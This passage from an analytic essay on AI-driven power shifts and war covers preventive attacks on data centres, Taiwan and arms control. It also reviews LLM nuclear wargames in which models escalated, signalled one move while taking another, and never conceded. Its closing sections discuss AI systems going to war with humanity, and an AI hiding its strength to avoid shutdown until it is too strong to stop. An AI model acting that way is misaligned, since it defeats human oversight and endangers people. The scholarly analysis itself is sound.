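Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why a state might not attack a rival to stop it from gaining a sudden lead through AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage to a rival's AI programme, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

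The most systematic work on this is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash. It sets out the conditions that would push a government towards a preventive attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises four of them from the later published version: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

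By this account, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting head start. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma in telling politicians how powerful AI may become, because this could prepare them but could also make them more willing to attack.

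The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. This makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows what it is worth and may have better weapons to defend its lead, while a state without it would have to risk war based on a forecast.

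Others expect attacks to be much more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 plan by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, is best known for the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every government would know this, none should try. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) comment on the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at one extreme on how likely preventive conflict is, and the RAND researchers at the other.

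MAIM depends on a government recognising a rival's bid for dominance in time to stop it. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a decisive training run may look like any other. The forum post *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the turning point only in hindsight, which gives rivals a reason to act too early. Secret sabotage is also harder to deter by threatening retaliation, because the victim may not know who did it. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. He would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

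The two approaches also conflict over data centres. Rivals can deter each other by threatening sabotage only if both sides' AI projects are vulnerable to it, but the RAND researchers recommend dispersing and hardening data centres so that no attack could achieve much. If only one country did this, it could sabotage its rival's AI without fearing the same in return.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In August, CNAS advised American policymakers to rehearse when and how they might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, says that the CNAS report suggests military strikes and that many people considered this reckless. In the report, Stokes treats strikes as an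 extreme option that could lead to a general war. In his scenario the United States, the dominant power and the current leader in AI, would attack a rival that was about to catch up or overtake it. This fits Gilpin's account of preventive war better than an attack by a desperate laggard would.

### Taiwan as a trigger

A rival could also attack the supply of advanced chips, much of which comes from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. If the Chinese government feared an American AI lead, it could use its existing claim to Taiwan to justify putting pressure on the island. A blockade could slow American AI without an attack on American soil.

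Taiwan resembles the disputes over sources of strength that Powell analysed, in which a state that gives something up also weakens its position in the next round of bargaining. Compromise is therefore harder to reach than it would be if only prestige were at stake. The United States might fight for Taiwan partly to protect its future lead, and China might act partly to prevent that lead.

But this motive has limits. Chip factories rely on machines, materials and expertise from many countries, so China might capture the factories but be unable to run them. A blockade would also hurt Chinese firms that buy chips from Taiwan. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so if an intelligence explosion were only months away, cutting off the supply of new chips might come too late to prevent it. Taiwan is a more plausible target in a race that lasts several years.

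### What the leader might do with its lead

Gilpin expected a state to try to change the system when the benefits exceeded the costs. A sudden AI lead could raise the benefits or lower the costs, so the leading state might impose new rules without waiting to be challenged. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists, as one possibility after a company, country or coalition builds AGI first, that not much would happen, because bottlenecks would slow further progress and competitors would soon catch up.

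The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 that the United States should build a large enough lead in AI to give up some of it for safety work, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a preventive war before the United States got that far. The United States would also have to intimidate China into accepting the regime, or disarm China without unbearable losses, and it might not make safety a priority. They add that an American monopoly on advanced AI could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

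The leading state might also be unable to make others obey, even with superior technology. CNAS stresses that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, and that this might not always work or be worthwhile. Weisiger points to Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had plenty of military power but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. He expects people who suspect AI propaganda to resist foreign rule even harder.

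Economic pressure seems the more likely method. The leading state could decide who may buy its chips, run its models or trade with its bloc, as the United States already does in part. These rules might never lead to a battle. But if they worked as Davidson describes, they could make a rival economically irrelevant, and the rival would have reason to resist before that happened.

### Other countries and smaller wars

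Most countries would be neither the leader nor its main rival. Anton Leicht, a researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, thinks that by default countries without their own leading AI models will face much of the risk and get few of the benefits. That gives them a reason to join whichever side offers access to AI. They could also ally against the leader. In Davidson's model, every country that joins or leaves a bloc changes which bloc grows fastest, so a leader with less than half of world output would need allies.

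Countries do sometimes change sides, though it can be slow and difficult, especially for a country that depends on a great power for its defence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how three military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Armenia moved away from Russia and towards the West after Azerbaijan's military operation in 2023, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine. A new patron's promises are untested, so an opponent may be tempted to test them.

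Kempkey and colleagues are mainly interested in how smaller wars could draw in great powers. They write the chance of this as a product:

rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of successful de-escalation)

Because the factors multiply, failing to calm 2 per cent of escalating crises instead of 1 per cent would double the risk, even if nothing else changed. The paper predicts that AI will make great-power involvement and escalation somewhat more likely. Autonomous weapons could hit the wrong target, machines could leave leaders less time to decide, and fabricated images could confuse the people trying to stop a crisis. Better warning systems could offset some of these dangers.

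The main evidence against this argument is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars led to no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but governments managed it successfully. They note that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. The absence of a direct war can't show whether the danger was small or the management was good, and false alarms are only indirect evidence about proxy wars. Kempkey and colleagues concede that the increase in risk may be small.

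The South China Sea has been described as the most acute current case of a local conflict that could draw in larger powers. Chinese pressure on Philippine ships could trigger the Philippines' defence treaty with the United States. India and Pakistan now have great-power backers on opposing sides, and at least six outside states support the parties in Sudan's civil war. Corinth and Serbia played similar roles in earlier wars, and a theory about two rivals had trouble explaining those roles too. A lead in AI could raise the stakes of a local conflict that it did not cause.

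### Two theories with different predictions

Most of the literature on AI and war relies on preventive-war reasoning rather than hegemonic war theory. The two overlap, but they place the danger at different times and suggest different remedies:

| | Preventive-war reasoning | Hegemonic war theory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | An expected shift in the odds of winning a war | A ranking and rules that no longer match power |
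| Time of greatest danger | Before the shift is complete | After the shift, while the old order remains |
| First mover | The state that expects to become weaker | Either the rising or the dominant power |
| Remedy | A credible promise, or a slower shift | A new order that the major powers accept |

None of the four RAND conditions that Clark summarises involves prestige or the rules of the system. All four could hold even if every country's rank matched its power perfectly today. The case for a preventive attack on an AI programme therefore doesn't depend on Gilpin's theory being right.

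Hegemonic war theory applies more to what would follow if nobody attacked, which is the more likely case if Fearon is right about deterrence. A leading state might have far more economic power than before while its rival kept a veto, a large nuclear arsenal and influence over its neighbours. Gilpin would expect pressure for new rules. But he also thought a clear hierarchy made a system stable, and an American lead would make the hierarchy clearer, so his theory gives no simple prediction for that case. A Chinese lead would fit his usual account better.

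The speed of change also weakens the comparison with Gilpin's cycle, in which dominant powers spend decades paying for commitments they can no longer afford while reputations slowly adjust. A shift that took months would leave little time for either process.

### Closing the gap peacefully

Governments could agree to limit the most dangerous AI development, but each would want proof that the others were complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Kreps and colleagues volume that ordinary arms control suits AI badly, because military and civilian systems are often the same and inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that made military systems easier to distinguish from civilian ones. Companies might join because governments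 would pay more for compliant products and shut noncompliant ones out of their markets.

Even a limit that governments can verify may not stay effective. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make controls on large data centres less useful. Such limits could still slow the shift in power, and in Fearon's model slower shifts leave more room for bargains.

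Sharing the benefits could also make peace better for the rival than war. In the example above, once both sides knew that *p* was 0.8, the leader could offer its rival 0.25 of the benefits, more than the 0.1 the rival could expect from a war. But the leader might take this share back after becoming even stronger. It could easily stop an annual payment, for example. Factories or knowledge that the rival already has would be harder to take away, but they would also help the rival catch up, which the leader may not want.

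Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They see two main obstacles. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer. The country's leaders or their aims may also change, so a sincere promise from one government may not reassure anyone about the next. These obstacles make public commitments weak on their own. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, using hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on war powers. The strongest measures would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival, but many depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

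Their argument is more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. A government that is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one, may need only a little reassurance to forgo a preventive war. The promise may also have to last only until the rival catches up. Uncertainty can therefore make a desperate attack harder to justify, although it can also hide a real shift in power.

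Shared danger may also help. In a RAND model of the race, each side decides whether to speed up by weighing the advantage of being first against the risks of AGI itself. Both sides speed up if being first seems worth almost any risk, but if both think a rushed system could destroy them, each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that growing common risks could create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation depends on leaders believing in those risks, but the belief that AI is so powerful could also make a preventive attack more attractive.

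States can make some preparations without an agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the AI race. These steps could make a gap between power and the rules less dangerous, though they would not close it.

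Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with safety research, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi told their officials in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI. Exchanging safety methods through this channel would be easier for either government to accept than inspections of data centres, but it would not change the balance of power.

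## AI systems as decision-makers in a power shift, and as parties to one

In every case so far, people decided whether to fight. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as sources of analysis and advice. A model that recommended fighting whenever power was shifting could affect whether a state went to war, even if the model never gave an order. Some writers also ask whether AI systems could themselves become the rising power.

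Words such as "chose" and "threatened" are shorthand when applied to AI systems or to states. A language model produces text, and in these experiments a program treats the text as a decision.

### Three models in 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

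The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads but 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

In each turn, a model first reflected on the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signalled what it meant to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides did this at the same time, and each learned the other's signal and action only afterwards.

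The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave them descriptions of the actions but hid the score for each: −95 for surrender, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental.

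Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, if only symbolically, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, at about 7 per cent of all choices.

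The rules help explain why none of the AI models made concessions. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The formula may not have been available to the models, but the changes in territory were. In Fearon's model of war, both sides can prefer a deal to fighting because war destroys lives and wealth. In Payne's game, one side could gain territory only if the other lost it, so no deal could benefit both.

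### Does this support power transition theory?

In two of his scenarios, Payne described one state as the rising challenger and the other as the established hegemon, with Alpha rising in one and Beta in the other. He does not say how many games used these scenarios, but his results tables imply six, and Claude played in five of them. He concludes that the games validate the main predictions of Organski's power transition theory.

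The models wrote much as the theory would predict. Playing the rising power against a copy of itself, Claude called the crisis "my decisive moment as the rising power". By the fifth turn it was close to defeat and judged that it could not win with conventional forces. Two turns later it threatened the other side's cities and won. In another game, Gemini played the hegemon. Just after the challenger carried out a nuclear demonstration, Gemini wrote that replying with anything less than a direct nuclear threat would show that this brinkmanship was working. Pericles made much the same argument against revoking the Megarian decree.

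However, much of this was already in the models' instructions. The scenario included the line "This is your moment to challenge the established order" for the rising state, and a warning to the hegemon that backing down would trigger a cascade of challenges around the world. In one game Claude, as the declining hegemon, signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy cities. Its reason was that accepting its losses would "trigger cascade effects globally".

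Payne's evidence that the models saw a closing window of opportunity has the same problem. Claude cited an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". The phrase isn't in the scenarios as Payne printed them, so it probably came from separate instructions to the side he designated as the aggressor. Payne also gave Beta's leader a written profile, which describes him as having staked his reputation on proving his state equal to its rivals, so the experiment can't show that the models themselves care about rank.

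Payne also reports that aggressors escalated faster in these games, and takes this as strong support for the claim that rising powers take risks. But Alpha was the aggressor in every game, including those where it was the declining hegemon, so the result for aggressors does not isolate the behavior of rising powers.

GPT-5.2's conduct suggests the opposite. Judging by the quotations Payne prints, it was the rising power in both of its power-transition games against Claude. It lost both games and never went beyond limited nuclear use in either. Payne concludes that the player's identity mattered more than the structure of the situation, which fits poorly with a theory that explains war by structure.

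More basically, neither state's power rises in these games. Alpha and Beta each have the same forces whichever state the scenario calls the challenger, and fighting only reduces them. In Gilpin's theory, a state's capabilities outgrow its standing over many years. Payne changed the label but not the capabilities, so he tested how three models write about a power transition after reading a description of one.

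Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about Thucydides, credibility and closing windows of opportunity. An official who described a rising rival to such a model might receive advice that repeats hegemonic war theory and mistake it for an independent opinion.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. Newer models have also replaced the three he used, as he expected they soon would.

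### Later simulations

Later work supports Payne's finding about deadlines better than his findings about power transitions. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that came with them.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, could, because he changed one condition at a time in a much simpler game. In each round the players either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The best result was to attack a passive opponent, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and the worst was to be passive under attack. Four models played 80 games under each condition:

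| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two players, told there would be exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could send public messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% |

When players know which round is the last, they have no future rounds to protect, so each expects the other to attack then. That gives each a reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Attackers in this game also never faced retaliation, which may be why most of the wars began in the first round. Chupilkin lists shifting power among the conditions such experiments could explore. Letting one player's chance of winning grow each round would test preventive-war reasoning far more directly than Payne's labels do.

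Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models with multiple-choice questions instead of a contest. The models included GPT-5.2 and later models from Anthropic and Google. Experts wrote the 151 scenarios on which the questions were based, and each model answered every question five times. In crises where escalation was possible, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

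This looks very different from Payne's 95 per cent, partly because his figure is a share of games and the benchmark's is a share of answers. Even a long game counts towards his total if it includes one nuclear strike. His count also appears to include any action that scored 450 or more, and two of those actions are threats against cities rather than strikes. One of his tables lists only 28 choices at that level that were followed by another turn, out of 658 choices altogether. Choices on final turns would add to the 28, but nuclear use was clearly much rarer per decision than the 95 per cent figure suggests. The rest of the difference may arise because the benchmark had no opponent and no territory to lose.

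The benchmark also provides some evidence that models will compromise. In a follow-up test on arms control, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed answers and propose their own. The models did so in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed some form of conditional cooperation.

However, the answers were the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so one of Payne's games might go quite differently if he repeated it. The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

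Details of the prompt changed the results in other tests too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models in a game about Greenland's sovereignty escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, that paper also found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

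The blog post *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports an informal test of newer models. In the scenario, a strike would save 1,000 civilians by killing 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States, but never struck the United States when it led China, although only the countries' names had changed. Claude Opus 5.5, a model of the same generation, did not decide by the victims' nationality.

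Hegemonic war theory assumes that any state in Sparta's position would feel much the same pressure. If a model's choices depend on the name of the country or the language of the question, it is a poor substitute for a state in tests of the theory, and using it to advise a real state would be worrying.

Some critics doubt that such games should guide policy. Matlin's *Position* (2026) argues that wargames that rely on language models should not inform plans or doctrine without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that for now they are useful mainly for finding faults in the models. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons draws attention away from more realistic threats. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson describe their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a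 border dispute, and say that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

### AI as the rising party

In these simulations, AI systems stood in for states. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) asks whether AI systems could themselves become a party to a war. He considers systems that have goals conflicting with human goals, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, while much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

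Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model, so he has to explain what would stop humans and AI from making a deal. One obstacle is that they might disagree about who would win. They have never fought a war, an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of its odds of victory, and biological weapons might not affect software. Many people might also feel certain of winning because they assume AI can only ever be a tool.

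Another obstacle to a deal is that AI would keep getting stronger. More data and compute make AI systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may come to improve itself. People would expect a stronger AI to reopen any deal made today, which would give them a reason to attack first. AI systems could foresee this and attack even earlier. The two sides might also have to bargain over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may switch them off. Both abilities are sources of strength, so any compromise would itself shift power. Goldstein takes his example of such a dispute, the Golan Heights, from Fearon.

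Goldstein also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Following Schelling, he argues that enemies limit their fighting by stopping at obvious lines, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, and that these lines work best when both sides have similar things to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities.

It is less obvious how separate AI systems could act as one side. Goldstein suggests they might begin with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for common projects, and eventually set up police forces and taxes. They could also fight without a government of their own, as rebels do in a civil war. He thinks weak states would be most at risk.

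Critics have questioned whether AI will advance in the sudden jumps that make this argument alarming. In 2023 the computer scientist Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in ability result from how researchers score tests. If a test gives credit only for perfect answers, a model that improves steadily can seem to leap from failure to success. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad as possibly one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion driven by AI self-improvement. Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find and bottlenecks to slow progress. Steady growth would still shift power, but Goldstein himself notes that bargaining can prevent war more reliably when the shift is gradual.

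Goldstein also treats humanity as a single party, which it has never been. Companies earn money by making AI more capable, and governments want it for use against one another. People might therefore keep strengthening AI, the supposed enemy, for years after they have reason to stop.

### Legal rights as a way to keep the peace

In a 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed a way to avoid such a war. They argue that as long as the law treats AI systems as property, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, and that a right not to be harmed would change this very little. They would instead give AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which companies already have. AI systems and people could then trade, so both would lose by fighting. The aim is to protect people, whether or not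 AI systems have any welfare of their own.

The earlier four-period example shows how this might work. The declining side, now humanity, expected 1.9 from attacking at once and at most 1.7 from peace, because the rising side's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose that trade adds 0.1 to the benefits in each period of peace and that war would end the trade. Humanity could then get up to 1.7 + 0.4 = 2.1 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

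But suppose the AI systems' chance of winning is about to rise to 0.95. They could then expect 3 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 2.75 from a later war, and would accept no less in peace. The benefits now total 4.4, which leaves at most 1.65 for humanity, so humanity would do better to attack at once. Trade of this size can offset a moderate shift in power but not a very large one.

Trade also depends on people having something to offer that is useful to AI systems. Farmers had good reason to feed horses until tractors did the same work for less. If AI systems became able to do everything for themselves, the gains from trade would shrink as their power grew, which is when people would need those gains most.

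Rights could speed up the shift in power too, since an AI system that owned money could buy more compute. Some of Goldstein's other suggestions would work against this, such as limits on how fast AI improves and a variety of designs that would make it harder for AI systems to act together. But he also suggests giving them a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or a democratic state of their own, which would make acting together easier. He offers these as ideas for further research, and a government probably could not adopt all of them.

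Goldstein suggests that AI systems might become citizens of existing democracies, but Rendall and colleagues point out that these systems could copy themselves and come to far outnumber people. If every copy had a vote, an AI system could win an election by making more copies of itself.

### How far Gilpin's theory fits

Goldstein cites Gilpin once, for the claim that shifts in power are a major cause of war. He does not use Gilpin's idea of prestige or describe AI systems as having a lower rank than their power warrants, so any closer comparison with hegemonic war theory goes beyond his paper.

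AI systems somewhat resemble a rising state, because they are gaining capabilities under laws that people wrote before any machine could make its own plans. Goldstein warns that if people persistently treat AI systems as having low status, negotiations with them could resemble the worst ethnic conflicts. He adds that people who deny that AI systems can be real agents may underestimate the systems' chance of winning. This is close to Hawtrey's case, in which a party's reputation lags behind its strength. On this comparison, giving AI systems legal rights would be a form of peaceful change. Carr thought that the powerful rarely make large concessions without pressure, whereas Salib and Goldstein hope that people will grant these rights early, out of self-interest.

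The likeness is weaker when it comes to the rising party's aims. Gilpin took a state's aims to be mainly those of its ruling coalition, which usually lasts for years. The models in these experiments often answered the same question differently when asked again. Future systems may have steadier goals, but nothing in Payne's games or the benchmark shows a lasting interest that a treaty could satisfy. AI systems also have no ruling coalition that could sign a treaty and make other AI systems keep it, though Goldstein describes how one might form through strikes and police forces.

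Even AI systems with steady, shared goals might not care about rank. Goldstein's argument assumes that they want power, autonomy and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Prestige helps a state because others give way to it without a fight. But people own the hardware that AI systems run on and can switch it off or retrain the systems, which no dominant power could do to a rising state. An AI system that wanted to keep its freedom might therefore try to stay underrated until it was too strong to stop, whereas a country in Hawtrey's account fights to correct a low reputation.

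Gilpin's theory might no longer apply if a superintelligence were beyond human control. Rendall and colleagues write that such a system "might itself become the hierarch", the ruler of a world that has never had one. Hegemonic wars are contests between powers that can each hope to win, and people might have no hope of defeating a superintelligence.
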